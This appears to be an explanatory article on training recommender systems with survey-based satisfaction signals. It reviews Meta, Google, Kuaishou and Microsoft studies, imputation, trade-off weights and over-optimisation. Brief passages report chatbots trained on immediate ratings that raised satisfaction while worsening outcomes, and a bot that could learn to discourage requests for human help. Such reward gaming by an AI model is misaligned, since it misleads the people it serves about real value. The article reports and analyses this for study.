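A survey can therefore add to what behaviour shows. But the question that did so asked people to predict almost the same thing the model predicts. A person knows whether she has a free evening tomorrow or is about to delete the app, and her answer could reflect this whatever she thought of the video.

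Users may also intend to return to an app that doesn't serve them well. Someone who opens the app every night out of habit and regrets it could truthfully answer "very likely" when asked whether she will return and "not at all" when asked whether the video was worth her time. A platform that trained on the first answer would learn to show her more videos like that one.

The other two questions may have failed to improve the prediction of next-day return for at least two reasons. Behaviour may already show whether a video was interesting or worthwhile, which would make the questions redundant. Or next-day return may depend so little on whether one video was worthwhile that even a perfect measure of its value would not help predict it. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, since people open an app for many reasons and see many videos on each visit. To distinguish between them,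 researchers would need an outcome closer to value, such as whether people still thought the time well spent a week later.

Wording may be part of the problem too. Cunningham and colleagues report that people almost always choose one of the top two answers on many five-point scales, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. Meta's version offered finer options, from "completely" to "not at all", which may have reduced the problem.

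### Fourteen days in the live feed

A platform can't ask about every video, so to use the survey in ranking it has to guess what people would have answered. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the probability, p, that a user would call themselves likely or very likely to return for more posts like a given video. They left out neutral answers. The ranking system then adjusted each video's score as follows:

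if p is above 0.76, new score = old score + α

if p is below 0.38, new score = old score − β · (0.38 − p)

where α and β set the strength of the adjustments. A video with a p of 0.5 keeps its score, while one with a p of 0.28 loses a tenth of β. Bakhshi and colleagues chose the upper threshold so that about 80% of the promoted videos would deserve it, and the lower one so that about 60% of the demoted videos would.

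The second model worked mostly from behaviour, including predicted likes and past engagement. The survey can still help by showing which patterns of behaviour go with wanting more, although the model's reliance on behaviour seems inconsistent with the claim that the survey is largely separate from it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison, a host who asked a few guests about the chips could better judge whether the next empty bowl meant that guests wanted more.

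One company told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of users' survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The improvement in predicting whether users return the next day came from using real answers, so it doesn't show how much a ranking system would gain from predicted ones.

In a 14-day randomised trial, the adjusted ranking had the following effects.

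| Measure | Change (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | 0.004 to 0.056 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 | 0.013 to 0.091 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | 0.069 to 0.269 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

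The paper labels the changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another. Percentages make more sense for sessions per user, which is a count. If they are percentages, the new ranking added about 3 sessions for every 10,000, and the true figure could be anywhere from just above zero to nearly 6. The table lists only the measures that changed significantly.

Complaints fell far more than sessions rose, which suggests that the adjustment was better at removing videos people disliked than at giving them a reason to return. Pressing "not interested" is a deliberate statement about a video, so the fall in complaints is also some evidence that people were happier with their feed. Bakhshi and colleagues don't report any survey comparing the two groups' satisfaction at the end.

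The trial compared the adjusted ranking with the existing one, but not with a ranking that used a model trained directly on next-day return. Such a model could have used the same behavioural data without a survey. The trial therefore shows that the change helped a little, but not that the survey was necessary.

### The case that behaviour is enough

Engagement ranking has tended to keep users. Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 18 people from universities, a research institute and seven large platforms. Several platforms reported long-running experiments in which users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it, with effects that lasted for months or years.

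Public figures support the claim about time. In 2020, largely chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, on average over three months. The evidence on retention comes mostly from what companies said at the workshop. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of ranking by engagement, because the ranked feeds used many other signals, including measures of quality.

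Behaviour can also be a better guide if a platform chooses the right kind. Workshop participants said that deliberate actions, such as bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a long comment, tend to matter more for retention than quick ones. Pinterest, where people save images and links to come back to, seems to have used deliberate actions successfully. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a recommender that learned from how people revisited content, without a survey, improved long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users. The researchers describe revisiting as a less sparse signal than some other behaviours, such as sharing.

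When Cunningham and colleagues wrote, they knew of no clear public evidence on whether predicted survey answers about single items correlate with long-term retention. Several companies said that predictions from at least one of their surveys did, but those from other surveys did not, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on how the company defined retention. Meta's paper now provides some public evidence, but only for the next day and a two-week trial.

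Two weeks may be too short to judge a ranking change. Facebook once removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but rose above the comparison group's within three months. In both cases the early change in engagement later reversed, so a small early gain or loss in sessions is weak evidence about the long run.

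If a survey predicts who will return no better than behaviour does, a company that cares only about whether users return can reasonably drop it, but one that wants to know whether they are glad they came still has a reason to ask.

### Asking about more than one item

None of these studies showed people a sequence chosen by a bandit and then asked them to judge the whole sequence. Milli and colleagues asked about single tweets. Bakhshi and colleagues asked about single videos, but they acknowledge that this misses the wider session and suggest surveys about whole sessions as a next step. Wang and colleagues' weekly question comes closest to measuring hindsight satisfaction, but it covered everything people did on the site.

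Some platforms ask users about a whole session, usually when they next open the app. This avoids interrupting the session, but users who were unhappy enough to leave for good never see the question. A ranking that drove away its least satisfied users could therefore appear to have improved satisfaction.

Broad questions also need huge samples. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes move overall satisfaction too little for a company to detect reliably. When Facebook made a major change to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. If that means a rise of half a percentage point from 30%, the sample-size formula applied earlier to the comics survey gives about 130,000 answers per group. A platform comparing two bandits might well find a larger difference, but with groups of forty it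 would have almost no chance of detecting a difference of half a point.

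## Whether a recommender can be trained on satisfaction, and at what cost

Few users answer surveys, so a recommender has little satisfaction data to learn from. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports that on Kuaishou, the survey question appears with about 0.5% of video views and gets a response less than 2% of the time, which works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views. A bandit that used survey answers as its only reward would learn nothing from nearly all of its picks.

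The usual remedy, called imputation, is to train a second model to predict the missing survey answers and use its predictions as the reward. These predictions can be biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a video's viewers are satisfied, and 3% of the satisfied viewers answer the survey but only 1% of the others do. Three-quarters of the answers will then be positive, and the model will predict far too much satisfaction.

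### A support bot that filled in missing replies

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's use of imputation in its customer-support bot. The bot was a contextual bandit, which means that it used information about each customer, such as their question and operating system, to choose whether to offer a solution, ask the customer to clarify the problem, or give up. After its final answer, it asked whether the solution had helped, and the reply was its main reward.

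Most customers didn't reply. Karampatziakis and colleagues therefore fitted a model to the replies they had, using clues such as whether the customer had clicked "None of the above", and used the model to fill in the missing replies. On held-out data, training on the filled-in rewards worked better than training on the real replies alone, though they don't say by how much.

They warn against using whether the customer asked for a human agent, even though it would have predicted the replies well. People probably ask for an agent because the bot has already failed them, so the request is a result of the bad experience rather than a cause. A bot whose reward depended on such requests might also learn to discourage them without solving any more problems.

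### Google multiplies engagement by predicted satisfaction

Google applied the idea to a large commercial recommender. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) builds on REINFORCE, a learning method that makes a choice more likely if high rewards followed it. Unlike the comics bandits, REINFORCE also gives each recommendation some credit for rewards that come later in the sequence.

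The survey asked people to rate an item they had recently used from one to five, and about 2% responded. In more than two million surveyed interactions, people who had finished the same share of an item often gave quite different ratings. The researchers counted a four or five as satisfied and trained part of the recommender's network to predict p, the chance of such an answer. This part could use what the network had learned from behaviour, but the survey answers could not change the rest of the network. The reward was then

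reward = engagement × p, if p is above 0.75

reward = 0, otherwise

The cut-off can change which video ranks higher. Suppose one video has 60 seconds of engagement and a p of 0.7, and another has 40 seconds and a p of 0.8. Plain multiplication gives scores of 42 and 32, so the first video ranks higher. With the cut-off, the scores are 0 and 32, so the second does. In live tests, plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement, while the version with the cut-off did both.

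Christakopoulou and colleagues tested the method for over a month by changing one of the systems that propose items for the final ranking.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

Bad outcomes fell by a larger percentage than good ones rose, perhaps partly because bad outcomes are rarer. If 90% of experiences are good, turning one in every thousand from bad to good raises the number of good ones by 0.11% and cuts the number of bad ones by 1%. The reported changes also imply that total engagement rose only if less than about a fifth of it was initially unsatisfying.

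Most survey answers were positive, perhaps because people prefer to rate things they enjoyed, so a model could score well by predicting that everyone is satisfied with everything. Giving negative answers three to five times as much weight in training worked best. The researchers then adjusted the predictions to match the share of positive answers in the survey, so a p of 0.75 applies to people who answer surveys, who may be easier to please than everyone else.

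A later method, *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), also predicts missing questionnaire answers but tries to correct for this selection bias.

### Kuaishou trains on the answers as they arrive

Kuaishou's January 2026 questionnaire method relies less on filled-in answers. Its researchers argue that earlier systems learn slowly from new answers because they train a satisfaction predictor separately from the recommender and add it afterwards. That criticism seems a little unfair to Google's system, which trained the two together and took in new data within a day.

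Kuaishou asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets them answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so Kuaishou gets no answers about videos that people skip immediately.

The main network learns from behaviour, and a small add-on learns from the questionnaire. The add-on uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a large network with few new numbers. If a layer is a 1,000-by-1,000 grid of weights, adjusting each weight separately would take a million numbers. LoRA can instead build the adjustment by multiplying a 1,000-by-8 grid by an 8-by-1,000 grid, which takes only 16,000. Because the add-on has so few numbers to learn, it needs fewer questionnaire answers.

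Two branches then combine the outputs of the main network and the add-on. The main branch ranks videos by likely behaviour and cannot change the add-on, while the satisfaction branch ranks them by likely questionnaire answers and cannot change the main network. This prevents the plentiful behavioural data from outweighing the answers.

A last step uses pairs of videos, one with a better questionnaire answer than the other, to correct the main branch directly. For each pair, training tries to reduce

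loss = −ln σ(0.1 · [(m₁ − m₂) − (s₁ − s₂)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Here m₁ and m₂ are the logarithms of the main branch's scores for the better and worse video, and s₁ and s₂ are the same for the satisfaction branch. The loss falls as the main branch raises the better video above the worse one. The push is strongest when the satisfaction branch separates the two videos clearly and the main branch doesn't, but the difference is small. If the satisfaction branch has a gap of 2 and the main branch has none, the push is only about a fifth stronger than in the opposite case. Real answers therefore decide which way the ranking moves, and predictions only slightly affect how far.

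The formula adapts direct preference optimization, a method for training chatbots on pairs of responses. The usual version compares the model with a frozen earlier copy of itself, but here the satisfaction branch replaces that copy and keeps learning.

The researchers rebuilt Google's method and SAQRec on their own system and compared both with the new method on stored data from two parts of the service. Judged by questionnaire answers, the top-ranked video was a good match in 47.7% of cases for the new method, 46.9% for SAQRec and 44.6% for Google's method in one part. In the other, the figures were 51.1%, 48.1% and 44.9%, respectively. The researchers then ran a seven-day live trial against the existing ranking.

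| Measure | First part of the service | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Satisfied answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

The effect on retention was tiny. If retention means the number of days each person used the app, and the average was five, the gain was about two extra days per thousand people.

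*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* interprets the increase in time spent in the app as a sign of sustained value to users. A week is too short to show sustained value, and content that is merely hard to stop watching would also lengthen sessions. The rise in satisfied answers is better evidence, although it comes from the same question that the method trains on.

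### Facebook Reels and the interest survey

In January 2026, Meta reported much larger gains for a survey model on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Surveyed users answer the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta converts the answers into two classes, match or no match, which makes them easier to model but discards differences within each class.

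A small model on top of the main ranker then predicts whether a video will match the user's interests. Its inputs include the main ranker's existing predictions about the user's behaviour, so it doesn't have to learn everything from scarce survey answers. Its output is one term in the final ranking formula, which gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and moves those with a low one down. Meta also uses the model at an earlier stage to find more videos that match.

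Before the survey model, Meta estimated interest with a hand-made rule. The rule's precision, the share of videos it identified as matches that were matches according to the survey, was only 48.3%. The new model raised precision to 63.2%. It also raised recall, the share of all real matches that a method finds, from 45.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that about 39% of surveyed videos were matches, which gives the following counts for every 1,000 videos.

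| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified as matches | 178 | 260 |
| Wrongly identified as matches | 191 | 151 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The old rule was easy to beat. Predicting "no match" for every video would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule was. The survey model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it picks out still don't match.

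In Meta's trial with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4%, low ratings fell 6.84%, and total engagement rose 5.2%. These gains are several times larger than Google's or Kuaishou's. Meta compared its model with a weak rule and used the model at more than one stage of the ranking, which may explain part of the difference. The companies also define their measures differently.

Meta is reporting on its own product, and it uses the same survey question to train the model and to evaluate it. Real people gave new answers during the trial, so the test isn't circular. But if the question is flawed, the model will learn the flaw and the survey won't reveal it. Someone who likes cooking could truthfully say that a twentieth cooking video matches her interests, even though she is tired of them. A different question, such as whether she is glad she spent the time, would be a fairer test.

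Meta also says that the model improved retention, but gives no figure. This is a little surprising, because in *Retentive Relevance*, answers to almost the same question did not significantly improve predictions of who would return the next day. Both results could be right, since a whole feed of well-matched videos might bring users back even if a single one would not.

### How much watch time is a satisfied viewer worth?

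A platform that wants both engagement and satisfaction has to decide how to trade them off. Suppose video A has an expected watch time of 60 seconds and a 0.3 chance of satisfying the viewer, while video B has 40 seconds and a 0.7 chance. A simple blended score is

score = watch time in seconds / 60 + λ × chance of satisfaction

where λ is the weight on satisfaction.

| λ | Score for A | Score for B | Shown |
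|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.02 | A |
| 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.25 | about equal |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.37 | B |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.07 | B |

B scores higher than A once λ is above about 0.83. The weight λ is the number of minutes of watch time the platform would give up for one more satisfied view. Showing B instead of A loses 20 seconds of watch time and adds 0.4 satisfied views, so the platform loses 50 seconds (0.83 minutes) per additional satisfied view.

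One way to set λ is to give random groups of users different values for several months and keep the value with the best result. The platform still has to define "best." If it chooses retention, satisfaction counts only to the extent that it brings people back, and the best λ could be zero.

A platform could instead choose a level of satisfaction and look for the smallest λ that reaches it. With only these two videos, an average satisfaction of 0.5 requires showing each half the time, which gives an average watch time of 50 seconds. Raising the target to 0.6 lowers the average watch time by another 5 seconds. I think this is a better way to present the decision to a company's managers, since it is easier to judge whether ten more satisfied viewers in a hundred are worth losing 5 seconds per view than to judge a value of λ. The platform could also let users set λ themselves, which would give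 them some of the control discussed under the fourth view.

Google's reward avoids λ by multiplying engagement by p, the chance of satisfaction, so a 10% increase in either is worth the same. This is still a choice about the trade-off. Raising p to a power greater than 1 would give satisfaction more weight, and Christakopoulou and colleagues found that this helped slightly when they didn't use the cut-off.

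The survey term does little when predictions are weak. If the model predicts a chance of 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, λ has to be above 3.3 for B to score higher than A. A platform could raise λ that far, but it would then give great weight to a prediction it has little reason to trust.

Raising satisfaction reduces watch time in this example, yet Kuaishou and Meta both reported more engagement along with better survey answers. Their old rankings may have left room to improve both. Companies are also more likely to launch and publicise changes that raise engagement, so the published trials probably understate how much engagement is usually lost.

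### When the prediction becomes the target

Predicted satisfaction is also a proxy, so it can disagree with users' actual satisfaction. The recommender favors items with high predictions, including some that the model overrates. The more items the recommender can choose from, the more of these overrated items it will find.

Suppose the true chance of satisfaction is normally distributed across videos, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The prediction equals the true chance plus a random error, which is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the recommender always picks the video with the highest prediction, the average results are as follows.

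| Videos to choose from | Predicted satisfaction | True satisfaction | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

True satisfaction still rises here because the errors are random, but it can fall if they favour a particular kind of item. For example, people who rate a repair video before trying the repair can't tell advice that works from advice that only sounds good, so a model trained on their ratings can't separate the two either. A recommender that relied on the model might fill the feed with convincing but useless videos.

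Adjusting the predictions to match past survey answers helps only partly, because those answers are about items the old recommender chose. A new recommender may choose items the model has little data on.

The clearest evidence of over-optimisation comes from Liang and colleagues' study, where training chatbots on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but made customers' purchases worse. A simulated user gave those ratings, rather than a model that filled in missing survey answers, so the result shows that over-optimisation is possible but not how common it is in recommenders.

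The evidence from recommenders themselves is less direct. Christakopoulou and colleagues used a second model to measure satisfied engagement, because real survey answers were too rare. They call its scores the "ground truth", although these are also predictions. In live tests, predicting whether someone would be satisfied worked better than predicting the exact rating, and they suggest that this may be because the second model was trained in a similar way. If so, part of the gain came from the similarity between the two models. However, real survey answers and likes also improved in their trial, so there is no sign that the recommender was merely exploiting the second model's errors.

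The best safeguard is to keep asking random users for real answers and to reserve some of those answers for evaluation. This takes a lot of traffic. In the earlier calculation for Facebook, detecting a half-point change in satisfaction took about 130,000 answers per group. At Kuaishou's rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, collecting that many would take at least 1.3 billion views per group. A large platform can manage that, but a small one would have to ask far more often or pay people to answer.

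Changing the recommender gradually also helps. Karampatziakis and colleagues penalised a new version of their bot for differing from the version that had collected the data. This made the data up to five times as informative about the new version, with little effect on its average reward. The penalty should also limit how far a recommender can exploit the predictor's mistakes, though it slows real improvements too.

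### What each objective needs and misses

Predicted satisfaction is only one of the objectives a designer could choose.

| Objective | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Logs that the platform already has | Whether people regret the time, and how much they liked what they chose |
| Engagement blended with surveys | Survey answers, a model to predict the rest, and a value for λ | People who never answer, and the session as a whole |
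| Retention | Weeks of waiting, or a forecast of who will return | People who return out of habit |
| A minimum on satisfaction | A satisfaction model and a chosen minimum | Differences above the minimum |
| A score for the whole session | Answers about sessions, and a way to learn from them | Which items helped, and anything people forgot |

Retention is easy to record but hard to improve. If 70% of users return the next day, a simple comparison would need about 40 million people in each group to detect a relative rise of 0.04%, roughly the change at Kuaishou. Companies can reduce this number by adjusting for each user's past activity, but a small service is still unlikely to have enough users to choose between two recommenders by comparing retention.

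A minimum on satisfaction suits platforms that mainly want to avoid bad experiences. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model that a platform uses to limit negative experiences. After its launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and survey answers in which users called content inappropriate by 2.06%. A minimum can also be easier to agree on than λ, since people who disagree about how much satisfaction is worth may still agree on what is unacceptable.

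The minimum should probably apply to the average across the items someone sees rather than to every item. A new video may have a low predicted chance of satisfaction only because the model has little data on it. If the recommender never shows that video, nobody can answer a survey about it and the prediction never improves. A greedy bandit makes the same mistake when it stops choosing an arm after one bad result.

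A score for the whole session comes closest to hindsight satisfaction, but it is the hardest to learn from. In *Surveys Without Questions*, Sinha, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out that a rating collected after ten clicks covers all ten and can't show which of them helped. If 75% of people endorse a session and replacing one item would raise that to 76%, a platform would need about 29,000 answers for each version to detect the improvement.

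Sinha and colleagues avoid the survey by estimating, after every click, how likely a customer of an electronics shop is to buy something. They treat a rise in this estimate as a sign of a good experience and a fall as a sign of a bad one. The estimates agreed reasonably well with survey answers, which were available for 0.7% of visits. But they count anything that makes a purchase more likely as good, which could include pressure to buy.

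Another shortcut is to calculate a session's reward from its items. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Modeling User Novelty-Seeking Intent in Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that researchers typically use the average item rating. In the comics study, averaging would have left the disagreement with hindsight satisfaction unchanged. The 2023 paper adds a bonus for variety within the session, which may help, but the designer then has to guess how much variety people want.

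A platform could also treat whole recommenders as the arms of a bandit. At the start of each session, the bandit would pick one of a few recommenders, such as one that repeats favourites or one that mixes in more variety, and the user's verdict at the end would be the reward. The bandit would not need to work out which items led to that verdict. If one recommender satisfied 85% of people and another 75%, a simple trial would need only about 250 answers for each to detect the difference. The bandit could still learn to favour a recommender that improves people's memory of a session more than the session itself, for example by saving the best items for last.
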